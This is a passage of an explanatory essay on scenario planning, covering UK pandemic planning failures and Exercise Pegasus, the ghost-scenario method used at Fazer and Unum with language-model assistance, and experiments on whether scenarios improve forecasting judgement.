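Planning for a different disease would not have corrected the belief that a pandemic was unstoppable. Hancock told the Inquiry that this belief was a much bigger error than planning for influenza instead of a coronavirus. He had an interest in blaming a policy he had inherited, though he had been responsible for it for 18 months before the pandemic. His predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed with him. Chris Whitty, who became England's chief medical officer in 2019, partly agreed but thought a government also needs a plan for when containment fails.

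Officials left countermeasures out of the worst-case scenario because their effect would depend on the virus. That is defensible when estimating how bad a pandemic could be, but planners then treated the resulting deaths as something to cope with rather than prevent. Suppose each patient infects two others. One case then leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If testing, isolation and other measures cut the average number infected by each patient to 0.8, 1,000 cases lead to only about 107 new cases in the tenth round. Planners have to investigate whether a country can achieve this, because it depends on the disease and on what people will accept.

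In the scenario for a new disease, by contrast, officials assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. They therefore treated tracing as certain to work in a small outbreak and gave it no role in a large one, so nobody had to find out how large an outbreak it could handle. Duncan Selbie, the head of Public Health England, told the Inquiry that he had never planned for mass testing or pressed the government to arrange it, according to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*.

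Cygnus could not expose the problem because it was set in the seventh week of a pandemic, when it is too late to contain the disease. The government later confirmed that the designers had not meant the exercise to identify ways of preventing widespread transmission.

Planners did not intend to stop the disease, so they did not examine what stopping it would cost. George Osborne, who ran the Treasury until 2016, said the department had never planned for asking everyone to stay at home for months. The risk assessment had left out one of the largest consequences of a pandemic. National output fell by 25 per cent between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown.

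After MERS, South Korea prepared laboratories to expand testing quickly and set aside beds for isolation. In January 2020 it began finding and isolating people with Covid-19 almost at once. South Korea's response doesn't prove that Britain could have done the same, because countries differ in too many ways, but it shows that officials were wrong to treat rapid spread as inevitable.

In a later statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, Hallett said that flawed planning had left Britain with an inadequate system for testing and tracing, and that ministers' failure to fix it made a national lockdown more likely. She also called February 2020 "a lost month", because all four governments knew that up to 80 per cent of people could be infected and still did not act with urgency. Better scenarios would have given the governments more options, but they might have been just as slow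 to use them.

### Why the lessons went unused

Officials knew about many of the weaknesses long before 2016. In 2003, after the first British case of SARS, participants in Exercise Shipshape drew attention to contact tracing, quarantine and border checks. The same year, Exercise Goliath in Northern Ireland showed the need for more discussion of how to prevent the initial spread.

| Weakness | Who had raised it | Position when Covid-19 arrived |
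|---|---|---|
| Tracing and quarantine | Participants in Shipshape and Alice | Tracing for small numbers only, no mass quarantine |
| Expanding test capacity | Participants in Alice | No system for mass testing |
| Health checks at borders | Participants in Shipshape and Alice, and a 2017 review | Work agreed in November 2019 but unfinished |
| Extra capacity in hospitals and social care | Participants in Shipshape and Cygnus | Plans unfinished |
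| Emergency legislation | Participants in Cygnus | Draft bill ready |

The only finished item in the table needed just lawyers and officials, while the others needed laboratories, staff and beds, which cost money every year even if no pandemic comes.

Many witnesses blamed a shortage of staff, especially after the government moved people to work on leaving the European Union. The Readiness Board did not meet for a year from November 2018. But Hammond had warned in August 2017 that the health department was putting too few resources into the work, and by April 2018 the board had already missed its first deadline. Hallett concludes that the board would have been late anyway. Even before Cygnus, the department had suspended its study of how East Asian countries used quarantine.

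Secrecy also made it easier to leave work unfinished. People outside the government had the strongest reasons to ask what had happened to the recommendations, but most did not know they existed. The Local Government Association obtained the Cygnus report only after another organisation went to court in 2020, and the association's chief executive said that knowing about the possible need for quarantine would have changed local plans. Care home companies could not learn from the exercise, which had shown how much hospitals would depend on them.

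### Agreement among advisers

Hallett also found that "groupthink" had often undermined scientific advice. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief* defines groupthink as a tendency for people in a group to think about the same things in the same way. Civil Service World's *Covid inquiry* reports that several former ministers, including David Cameron and Osborne, saw groupthink as part of the problem, while other senior figures did not mention it.

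Much of the evidence points to the simpler explanation that officials decided what the advisers would discuss. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on the committee for new respiratory viruses, said that its agendas were so full of set tasks that members had no time to consider the unexpected. The chair of the vaccination committee could not remember the health department ever asking it about pandemics other than influenza. Scientists whose agenda is set for them may often disagree with one another and still never question the scenario.

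Jonathan Van-Tam, who had chaired Barclay's committee, thought advisers should keep to the questions put to them. Whitty wanted them to spend about a fifth of their time on things the government had not asked about, and Hallett agrees with him. Oliver Letwin, a former minister responsible for emergency planning, said he could not have overruled the scientists but thought he should have asked whether they were answering the right questions, a question an amateur may be better placed to ask.

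Hallett made ten recommendations. She wants governments to replace the single worst case with a range of scenarios for each risk, and to consider how to prevent an emergency as well as how to cope with it. She also wants a permanent independent body to advise on emergencies, and regular scrutiny by "red teams" of outsiders who challenge plans and the advice behind them. She recommends a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with a published report within three months of each exercise and, within six months, a plan that says who will do what.

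A red team could well have noticed the missing scenario or asked why Cygnus started in week seven. It would have done little to get the abandoned actions from Alice completed, because the participants in that exercise had already asked good questions. A published plan with names and dates would have helped more, by making it obvious that nobody was doing the work.

### Exercise Pegasus

In its response to Hallett, the UK Government accepted that the country should have been better prepared. It held a new national exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025. Beforehand, 17 local resilience forums took part in a tabletop exercise called Solaris, and The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reports that they complained of inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources. The organisers planned to use this feedback when designing the Pegasus scenario.

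| | Alice | Cygnus | Pegasus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | MERS | Influenza | An invented enterovirus |
| Start of the story | Three patients in hospital | Seventh week of a pandemic | Emergence of the disease |
| Main exercise days | One | Three in a row | Three over six weeks |
| Participants | Health officials | More than 950 people | Thousands of people |

The imaginary virus was an enterovirus from a fictional island. Most enteroviruses cause mild illness, but some can lead to meningitis or paralysis. According to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the three exercise days dealt in turn with the emergence of the disease, containment and mitigation. Participants therefore had to consider how to stop the disease, which those in Cygnus had no chance to do. By choosing a virus that was neither influenza nor a coronavirus, the designers also avoided repeating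 Covid-19.

Every government department took part, along with the devolved governments and outside organisations. According to *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), these organisations included VODG, an association of voluntary bodies that support disabled people. Hallett had criticised earlier exercises for leaving out such organisations and paying little attention to vulnerable people.

Pegasus still used only one disease. Ministers said that its lessons would apply to many diseases and ways of spreading, much as officials had once said about influenza. To test this claim, the organisers could check which decisions from each exercise day would have been wrong for a virus with a different route of infection or a longer period without symptoms.

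By late March 2026 the government had replaced the 2011 strategy with one that drew on early findings from Pegasus. In *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*, the UK Government promises larger stocks of the chemicals and equipment needed for testing, which addresses one of the weaknesses raised in Alice. The strategy aims to prepare for different scenarios and improve capabilities by 2030, but the government states that it is not a plan for responding to a pandemic. Sarah-Jane Marsh told the board of NHS England in *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* that work on a separate response plan was under way.

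A fourth phase of Pegasus, on recovery, was due in summer 2026, according to a minister's answer in Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025*. The UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* schedules the full report for winter 2026, more than a year after the day on containment. If the recovery phase counts as part of the exercise, Hallett's three-month limit would start when that phase ends. But councils and hospitals could have used a report on the first three phases much sooner, and a new disease could arrive before they receive one.

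## Fazer and Unum: writing down the future a strategy already assumes

British officials had written that a pandemic could not be contained, but they treated this as a fact about disease rather than an assumption of their plan. Wack dealt with a similar problem at Shell by presenting the expected future as a scenario and asking what would have to be true for it to happen. Rafael Ramírez and Trudi Lang, who run scenario programmes at the University of Oxford, have built a method around that step. Planners first write down the organisation's ghost scenario, the future its strategy takes for granted, and then write scenarios that contradict it.

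The Finnish food company Fazer used the method in 2024, and Unum Limited, the British arm of an American insurer, used it in 2025. *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by Ramírez, Lang and colleagues, describes both cases. Two of the four authors developed the method and the other two work for the companies, so all four had reasons to think well of it.

### Finding the ghost scenario

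In July 2022 the air temperature in Britain passed 40 degrees Celsius for the first time. Rails heated to about 62 degrees and bent, and many trains did not run. Lang and Ramírez use this example in *How Ghost Scenarios Haunt Strategy Execution* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). The network's designers had assumed, without saying so, that the climate would continue as before.

Lang and Ramírez compare the problem to the drawing in which people see a vase or two faces, but never both at once. Managers who concentrate on what their company should do lose sight of the conditions in which it will act. Common planning tools have the same limitation. A list of strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats describes a company in present conditions, and a war game usually tests competitors' moves in a single future.

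The published version of the Oxford article, *A Faster Way to Build Future Scenarios* (2025), sets out six steps. Planners identify who will use the scenarios and for which decision. They list the assumptions in the ghost scenario and choose three to five to challenge. They then research how each could turn out differently, write scenarios in which it does, and make sure the intended users work with them. People find and choose the assumptions, and language models help from the research step onwards.

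Fazer's planners identified the future their strategy assumed by interviewing senior managers, while Unum's used strategy documents, board minutes, company announcements and a recent survey of executives. In an interview, planners can ask a manager why she expects steady sales, but board papers can show beliefs the company has spent money on, even if nobody would defend them today. Both methods can miss an assumption nobody has said or written down, such as the boiler company's dependence on fitters.

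Because senior managers approve the choice of assumptions, they are more likely to use the scenarios, but they can also avoid the assumption they would least like to discuss. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a planning team wrote three futures after a new director asked for a twenty-year strategy in 2005. In one of them, the centre linked NASA with commercial and foreign partners. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, which kept the traditional assumptions. The idea of working with partners caught on later. Under the Oxford method, those leaders would have had a say in which assumptions to challenge, and they would probably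 not have picked the one about commercial spaceflight.

### Fazer and the failing crops

Fazer makes confectionery, bread, flour and plant-based drinks, and it wanted new ideas for its annual strategy discussions. Its managers began by asking what would happen after a "double digit volume drop" or a radical fall in profit margins, but soon found these questions too narrow. Like a sensitivity test, each question specified a result for Fazer but not its cause. If chocolate sales fell by 15 per cent because customers had switched to a cheaper brand, Fazer could lower its prices or advertise more. If they fell because the cocoa harvest had failed, advertising would not help, and competitors would be short of cocoa too. A manager who knew only the sales figure could not choose a response and would have no particular reason to think about cocoa.

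The strategy team looked outside the company and asked whether an important market or the supply of raw materials could change dramatically. From the interviews, it listed 15 assumptions that all the managers agreed the business held, and the management team helped it pick three or four to focus on. In March 2024, 20 senior staff from departments including procurement, research, marketing and finance met for two days and worked on eight of the 15. A month later the strategy team had about six scenarios, and it dropped a few that were not distinctive or relevant enough.

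For the climate scenario, the team combined rising seas, higher temperatures and changing conditions for farmers into a future in which Fazer's crops do badly. They also explored how countermeasures could fail. Until then, they had seen climate change mainly as a reason to cut emissions. They now considered how poor harvests would affect Fazer's suppliers, operations and customers, and looked at projections of where crops will grow.

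Fazer's managers would have known that crops depend on the weather, but they seem to have overlooked the danger to their grain supply because they treated climate change as an emissions issue. An emissions target covers only the company's effect on the climate, so Fazer could meet it in full and still run out of grain.

### Unum and the paired cards

Unum Limited provides income protection, life insurance and other employee benefits to more than 2.8 million people in the United Kingdom. It grew quickly after the pandemic, when employers were hiring and salaries were rising, but by January 2025 the economy was sluggish. The strategy team had until May to give the board a set of scenarios and a draft strategy for 2030. The executives mostly expected current trends to continue and AI to disrupt employment moderately. The team sorted their assumptions into 15 topics.

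In February the company held a one-day workshop for its own specialists, public affairs consultants and an executive who had recently helped lead a close competitor. The organisers gave each group pairs of cards with opposing claims. The claim on one card might be that AI creates highly skilled jobs, and on the other that it puts large numbers of people out of work. The groups then had to map a plausible chain of events leading to a particular set of outcomes by 2040.

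The cards may also have made it easier for staff to speak up, because people can argue for a claim they have been given without seeming to attack the board's strategy. The 2040 horizon let them describe large changes without saying the 2030 plan was wrong. However, executives can accept a scenario set in 2040 and still leave the problem to their successors. To test a strategy that ends in 2030, they need to know which events on the map would happen before then.

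The final scenarios tested two assumptions, one about how AI would affect the demand for workers and the other about how far the government would intervene, especially in the labour market. Unum depends on both because it insures people who have jobs, and the cover they need depends on what the state already provides. With two assumptions and four scenarios, the set resembles the matrix of intuitive logics, but one of the four was the ghost scenario, the future the executives already expected. The team revised the other three until each clearly contradicted it.

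### What the language models did

| | Fazer | Unum |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Further analysis of the workshop's results | Finding sources on the 15 topics |
| Writing | Turning descriptions of 200 to 300 words into full scenarios | Stories about life in Britain in 2040, and three-minute videos |
| Check on the output | Discussions with outside experts | Staff read the original sources |
| Estimated time saved | 50% | 40% |

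The time savings are estimates by Ramírez and colleagues, and they cover only drafting narratives and making videos. The interviews and workshops took as long as before. The researchers also say that the companies would not have added videos and images without AI, so some of the saving is on work the companies would otherwise have skipped.

Unum's staff told the model to act as an expert scenario planner, argue both for and against an assumption, and link to its sources. Fazer's staff asked the model for a second opinion on each scenario, including reasons it might not be plausible. They also asked it to make their descriptions "more captivating". This is riskier because a more vivid story seems more likely even without new evidence.

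Unum's staff could check whether the original sources supported a claim, but this didn't show them what the model had left out. Outside experts like Fazer's are more likely to notice omissions.

### Whether a model can contradict common opinion

Language models learn from huge collections of text, and the opinions that appear often in it influence their answers most. *Mean Articulation Machines* argues that this makes them reliable for some strategic tasks and unsuitable for others. Finding blind spots sounds like one of the unsuitable tasks, because it requires someone to say what most people are not saying.

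In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) gave seven large language models (LLMs) seven choices that managers face, running each choice 50 times per model. On most of the choices, the models' answers favored the same side, such as distinctive products over low prices, long-term over short-term results, and AI that assists workers over AI that replaces them.

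The researchers then varied how they asked ChatGPT the questions in more than 15,000 trials. For the choices about products and about workers, no change reduced the share of biased answers by as much as 2 per cent. Answers to the other five moved by 22 per cent on average, but mostly because they had swapped the order of the options. In another 15,000 trials, they described the company's circumstances, sometimes in detail. This moved the answers by only 11 per cent on average, and sometimes towards the bias.

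The choice between assisting and replacing workers resembles one of the assumptions Unum tested. An insurer that asks a model about the future of employment could therefore get a reassuring answer, although advising one company is different from forecasting what most companies will do. The study does not show that the popular answers were wrong. Long-term thinking may be good advice for most companies, and the study gives no comparable figures for human managers, who read the same business books and may give similar answers.

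*Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the researchers still think models can help generate alternatives and identify blind spots. They advise managers to ask a model for the strongest case for the option it tends to reject. Unum's staff did something similar when they named an assumption and asked for arguments against it. A model can probably contradict an opinion that someone has pointed out to it. But a company that only asks a model what the company's blind spots are will likely get the ones business writers mention most often.

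The alternatives may also be too similar to one another. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories from ten models with stories that people had written from prompts on an internet forum. The models' stories resembled one another more than the human ones did. Telling a model what to avoid, or raising its randomness setting, did little to help. The study covered fiction, but if strategic scenarios follow the same pattern, a company that asks for four may get four versions of one story. Its competitors may get the same story from the same model, and they would all share a blind spot, as banks can when the Fed tests them against one recession.

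*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) argues that human foresight is also poor, because people extrapolate from memorable cases and trust weak explanations. It cites research in which models together rivalled groups of elite human forecasters, and other research in which they beat people in simplified strategic simulations. However, good forecasters usually stay close to the expected future, so these results do not show that models can write a convincing scenario that departs from it.

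There is at least anecdotal evidence that they can. UNSW Business School's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI* describes a manufacturer that used AI to turn bland supply chain stories into a scenario about a year-long blockade, after which its executives invested in local suppliers. The example comes from researchers who have developed their own guidance for AI-written scenarios. Chermack and colleagues, including Ramírez, call AI in scenario planning "under-explored", and several papers on the subject did not pass review for the journal issue they introduce.

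### Keeping the scenarios in use

Ramírez and colleagues report no later business results for either company and name no investment, product or contract that changed. They do write that Fazer's managers questioned basic parts of their business model, and that Unum's executives better understood how the main uncertainties could affect their decisions. The cases are good evidence that a company can write down its assumptions and produce scenarios to test them in about two months, but not that it then makes better decisions.

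Fazer's team learned that managers easily put scenarios aside unless they are part of existing strategy reviews, so it expected each of the company's businesses to identify the main issues it would face in every scenario. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe what can happen when scenarios are not part of these reviews. Managers at an American transport company had lively discussions about electric trucks but were reluctant to show their scenarios to top executives; one engineer feared they would "come across as fiction". At a city water utility, most operational managers did not know what to do with the scenarios they received. When someone proposed a similar exercise ten years later, few were interested.

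Schoemaker and Phadnis recommend combining scenarios with flexible strategies, monitoring of the outside world, an organisation that can change quickly, good decision-making and strong leadership. The last three are sensible but too general to be much help, but Schoemaker and Phadnis give useful examples of the others. Around 2011, the chemical company Alchemy tested its supply chain strategy for Asia against four scenarios and prioritised projects that worked in several of them. By mid-2014 those projects were progressing smoothly, and the company was suspending projects that suited only one scenario.

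The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the American armed forces, monitored signposts every quarter. Fifteen experts rated about 100 signals of change, and the agency discussed the 20 to 30 most relevant with its managers. It noticed early that companies were slowing their adoption of radio tags for tracking goods, and adjusted its plans. Schoemaker and Phadnis add that the most valuable signals are sometimes those that fit none of the scenarios, because they suggest the whole set needs revising.

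Companies also need a way to decide which scenarios deserve a response. UNSW Business School describes a procedure in which managers score each scenario from one to five for probability, effect on current business, urgency and disruption to strategy. They add up the scores, consider how much risk the company can bear, and choose a response ranging from immediate action to ignoring the scenario. Adding up the scores can hide important differences. An unlikely, distant scenario that would ruin the company scores 1 + 5 + 1 + 5, or 12, the same as one that scores three on every measure. Managers should therefore look at the separate scores before ignoring a scenario.

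Doing scenario work on a fixed schedule can also turn it into a formality. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study of climate scenarios in the public reports of 24 large Australian companies, many of which treated the work as a "box-ticking" exercise. Most gave little detail about how the scenarios had affected their strategy.

A company has to look for its ghost scenario again after it changes its strategy, because the new strategy will contain its own assumptions. For example, if Fazer started buying grain from regions with better projected harvests, it would depend on those projections being right.

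## Experiments on whether scenarios improve judgement

Fazer's managers questioned parts of their business model after working with scenarios, but they might have done the same after two days of ordinary discussion. Most published evidence for scenario methods, including the story of Shell, has the same problem. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention*, a paper on how to evaluate such methods, calls the many success stories "extremely weak from a scientific standpoint" because they don't show when the methods fail or why they work.

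Experiments could provide better evidence, but researchers have run very few. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three earlier experiments that tested whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement, and all three used students as participants. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) still described experiments on scenario planning as extremely rare.

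### What would count as an improvement

If the boiler company had held a scenario workshop before deciding on its factory, its managers might have noticed that their plan depended on the fitters. Their confidence in selling 80,000 boilers a year might have fallen by about as much as the facts justified. They might have decided to build the factory in two halves, and the company might have ended up richer.

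A company can achieve one of these without the others. Managers who have noticed the fitters may still build the large factory. If they build in two halves and sales stay at 80,000, they lose money on a sensible decision. Because luck affects results so much, a researcher would need to follow many companies for many years to detect an effect on profits. Confidence is much easier to study because participants can rate it in a few seconds, and several of the experiments measure little else.

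Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, list practitioners' aims for scenario planning, which range from challenging conventional thinking to improving an organisation's performance. They found that writers on scenarios rarely present solid evidence of how any particular step leads to any of these aims.

### Confidence and calibration

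Schoemaker reported some of the earliest experiments in *Multiple scenario development* (1993). Business students forecast quantities such as a profit margin or market share and gave a range around each forecast. After using scenarios, they gave wider ranges, so they had become less confident.

Whether that is an improvement depends on calibration, because the width of a range shows how confident a forecaster is but not whether the confidence is justified. A forecaster who gives ranges she is 90 per cent sure of is well calibrated if the true value falls inside them nine times out of ten. People's ranges are often too narrow, so widening them usually helps. But no one could plan a factory with a forecast of between zero and a million boilers, even though it would almost never be wrong.

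Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, found the opposite. Their 186 subjects forecast quantities such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate over the next fifty years, after reading one scenario, two scenarios or none about how the quantity might change. Reading any scenario made people more confident in their forecasts. Those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read only one, even though each scenario gave them a reason to doubt the other.

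Of the two experiments, only Kuhn and Sniezek's had a control group, and Schoemaker's students worked on issues they had chosen themselves and knew better. The measures also differed, because Kuhn and Sniezek distinguished a person's stated confidence from the uncertainty in her forecasts. They found that the number and type of scenarios did affect the uncertainty. Someone can feel surer of a forecast because she now has a story to support it, and still give a different range when asked for one.

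Seeing a second scenario can make people more confident in what they infer from the first. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports experiments in which people forecast what would happen in a given scenario, and some of them also saw a scenario with an opposing view of the future. Suppose a manager reads that gas will stay cheap and forecasts sales of 86,000 boilers in that case. Reading a separate scenario in which gas becomes expensive should not change her forecast, because she is still forecasting sales if gas stays cheap. But the participants who saw both scenarios made more extreme forecasts, equivalent to raising 86,000 to 90,000, and were more confident in them. Workshops that use sharply contrasting scenarios may therefore lead managers to exaggerate what each one implies.

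### Transport experts and real investments

Phadnis and colleagues tested scenarios on the kind of people who use them at work. They ran three workshops for American transport agencies that were deciding which roads, railways, ports and other projects to support over the next thirty years. The participants included owners of transport firms, logistics executives and government planners, and the agencies told them that their advice would inform real plans.

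A few days before each workshop, the experts said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then assigned each expert at random to one of three or four scenarios, with a similar mix of organisations in each group, and sent them a description of it. At the workshop, each group watched a video about its scenario and discussed what the region would need. Each expert used poker chips to divide 100 points among the investments, and vetoed one to three that would be wasteful in that scenario. The experts then answered the original questions again. After lunch the groups presented their conclusions to one another, and everyone answered a third time.

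At a state transport department, experts had changed 189 of 343 judgements (55.1 per cent) by the end of the day, either in the recommendation or in their confidence. At an ocean port, they had changed 198 of 285 (69.5 per cent). Average confidence at the port barely changed, from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale where 1 means certainty, because increases in some judgements offset decreases in others.

The experiments had no control group because the agencies wanted everybody's advice. People who answer the same question twice in a week often give slightly different answers, and nobody knows how many of these experts would have changed theirs without the scenarios. The port questionnaire had seven levels of confidence and the state department's had four, so small changes were more likely to show up in the port's results. This could explain part of the gap between the two percentages.

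The direction of the changes is better evidence that the scenarios had an effect. After the port experts had worked on a single scenario, 288 of 404 judgements had changed. Of these, 47 per cent had become more favourable to the investment and 53 per cent less favourable. For investments that the group had found useful in its scenario, 63 per cent of the changed judgements had become more favourable. For those it had found wasteful, 69 per cent had become less favourable. Careless answering would not produce this pattern, though a wish to agree with colleagues after a morning together might. The researchers kept the answers anonymous to reduce the pressure to agree.

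This shows that the experts took their scenarios seriously, but it doesn't show that their judgement improved. The researchers assigned the scenarios at random, so an expert who became keener on a new rail line might have become less keen if she had been given a different scenario. The afternoon session did at least let the experts see how the same investment would do in other scenarios.

Experts who had been completely sure at the start were the hardest to influence. About 36 per cent of their judgements changed after one scenario, both at the state department and at the port. At the state department, nearly 70 per cent of the less certain judgements changed. This is discouraging for finding blind spots, because people are usually certain of assumptions they have never questioned. Part of the difference may come from the questionnaire, since experts who were already certain could not become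 more certain.

The third workshop, at a federal agency, tested whether scenarios make people prefer flexible plans. For each of 13 types of infrastructure, 27 experts chose one of four strategies, which ranged from committing to specific projects to setting money aside. They chose the least flexible strategy 65 per cent of the time before the workshop and 50 per cent afterwards. They chose one of the more flexible strategies 12 per cent of the time before and 23 per cent afterwards.

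These experts moved towards the kind of plan that scenario planners recommend. However, they had read in the questionnaire how flexible each strategy was and had just spent a day hearing how uncertain the future is, so some may have given the answer they thought was expected. The statistical test also treated the 351 pairs of answers as independent, although they came from only 27 people. Flexibility has a cost, as it did for the boiler company, and nobody could check whether the benefit justified it here.

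### Decisions in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments allow researchers to use a control group. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. For example, a manager may approve a plan that "saves 200 of 600 jobs" but reject one that "cuts 400 of 600 jobs", although the plans are the same. Scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated that quality themselves. Students who enjoyed the exercise may have rated their decisions more highly.

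*Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) used a business game in which the score did not depend on the players' opinions. Strategic persistence means keeping a strategy because it used to work. Derbyshire and colleagues describe an earlier randomised experiment that showed how strong this tendency can be. All participants had the same task, but some were shown good past results for their organisation and others were shown poor ones. Those shown good results were less likely to recognise that they had to change.

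Healey and Hodgkinson's game lasted several rounds, and players could succeed only if they switched strategies. Players who had imagined different futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy and therefore to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less if players had done very well with the old strategy, like the boiler company's managers after nine good years.

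This experiment is among the best evidence for scenarios because the researchers knew which strategy was right. But in the game they built, changing strategy was always right. If scenarios simply make people more willing to change, they would help in this game and do harm in one where the old strategy still worked. A fair test would include both games and check whether players with scenarios could tell them apart.

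An experiment on product demand had a less favourable result. Participants saw past sales, forecast the next period and decided how much to produce. Those who also received a best-case and a worst-case scenario made less accurate forecasts, and their production decisions were further from optimal. They seemed to rely on whichever scenario matched the latest sales figure and discount the other. A manager who does this after a good month will treat the optimistic scenario as confirmation.

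### Why detailed stories seem likely

A story with more events in it is less likely to come true, because every event has to happen. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) ≤ P(A).

People often judge a detailed story to be more likely than one of the events in it, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Suppose the boiler managers put the chance of sales falling to 50,000 at 5 per cent. They then hear the story of the ban, the fitters and the heat pumps, and put the chance of the whole story, including the fall in sales, at 15 per cent. The two figures cannot both be right, because the story is only one of the ways sales could fall.

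People overrate the likelihood of stories that are easy to imagine. Wright and Goodwin write in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability* that a sequence of events seems even more likely when each event causes the next. If a story has five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole story is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. A reader who finds every step convincing may feel much surer than that. Readers of *AI 2027*, a long, detailed story about advanced AI published in 2025, may overrate its likelihood in the same way.

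Schoemaker thought that planners could use the fallacy to their advantage. Managers tend to be overconfident, giving too little weight to extreme outcomes. A vivid story makes an extreme outcome seem likelier than it should, so the two errors partly cancel out. In the example, the 5 per cent may have been too low, and the story may have brought the managers closer to the truth. But the two errors may not be the same size, and a manager who started with a sensible range would end up with one that is too wide.

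Later researchers have not confirmed this explanation. Derbyshire and colleagues write that they could not reproduce Schoemaker's findings in a similar experiment, and that Phadnis and colleagues could not reproduce them either. The study by Phadnis and colleagues is weak evidence against the findings, because its participants, who were transport experts, read finished scenarios instead of writing their own and rated their confidence in a recommendation instead of giving a range. Derbyshire and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss because their experiment was closer to Schoemaker's.

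### Probabilities that add up to 158 per cent

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that scenarios could make experts' judgements worse. In his best-known study, some 280 experts made about 28,000 predictions about politics and economics, and they usually did no better than simple statistical models. Experts who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds, whom he called foxes, forecast better than those who relied on one big theory, whom he called hedgehogs.

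*Mind Wide Open*, a blog post about Tetlock's book, summarises an experiment in which he asked experts to imagine many possible futures for the Japanese economy and for Canada, which might have broken up. Before the exercise, the probabilities they gave to the different outcomes added up to about 100 per cent. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158 per cent.

The following figures are invented but have the same total. Exactly one of the three outcomes will occur.

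| Outcome | Before the exercise | After the exercise | After, rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec stays in Canada | 80% | 70% | 44% |
| Quebec leaves and the rest stays together | 14% | 45% | 28% |
| Quebec leaves and the rest breaks up | 6% | 43% | 27% |
| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% (after rounding) |

The expert has thought about each outcome separately. When she pictures the Atlantic provinces staying with Ontario while Alberta turns to the United States, a break-up seems quite possible, but she doesn't lower the probabilities of the other outcomes to compensate. If she bet according to her figures, she would pay 70, 45 and 43 cents for three tickets, exactly one of which will pay a dollar, and would lose 58 cents whatever happened to Canada.

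Dividing every figure by 1.58 brings the total to 100 per cent, but the chance that Quebec stays has still fallen from 80 to 44 per cent, although she has learned no new facts about Canada. Tetlock's experts also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, so they became less accurate as well as less consistent.

The foxes who specialised in the country concerned were the most affected and did worst in this exercise, although they are the people a company would most want at a scenario workshop. They knew enough to fill in the details of each story and were open-minded enough to take it seriously. Hedgehogs avoided the mistake because they dismissed the strange stories.

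One defence of scenarios against this finding is that Canada stayed together, so anyone who raised the chance of a break-up was bound to look less accurate. Before a real surprise, such as the oil crisis of 1973, raising the estimate would have improved the forecast. Scenarios probably help people who have given a possibility no thought, and mislead people who have already thought about it carefully. But probabilities that add up to 158 per cent are wrong whatever happens, and inflated estimates can be expensive. The divided factory pays for itself only if the chance that customers will abandon gas is at least 13 per cent. If a workshop raises the boiler managers' estimate of that chance from a justified 8 per cent to 20 per cent, they will spend more on protection than it is worth.

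### Scenario training and probability training

Tetlock later helped run a large forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment from the tournament's first year, September 2011 to April 2012. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training, with about 177 people in each combination of training and working arrangement.

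Each course took about 45 minutes. In scenario training, people learned to think of new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. They also learned not to expect too much change or let their probabilities add up to more than 100 per cent. In probability training, people learned to start from how often similar events had happened, average estimates from different sources and avoid overconfidence.

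The researchers scored everyone with the Brier score. For each outcome, they took the difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it did not), squared it and added up the results:

Brier score = Σ (forecast − outcome)².

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. In the Canada example, the expert scores about 0.06 (0.04 + 0.02 + 0.004) before the exercise and about 0.47 afterwards, even with rescaled figures.

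Forecasters with scenario training were more accurate than those with none, and those with probability training were more accurate still. The table shows average Brier scores (lower is better) for questions open for at least a month.

| Training | Alone, first week | Alone, last week | In a team, first week | In a team, last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
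| Probability | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Scenario training gave a small and not entirely consistent advantage. In the last week, team forecasters who had scenario training did slightly worse than those who had no training. In the second year, Mellers and colleagues kept only the most effective methods and dropped scenario training.

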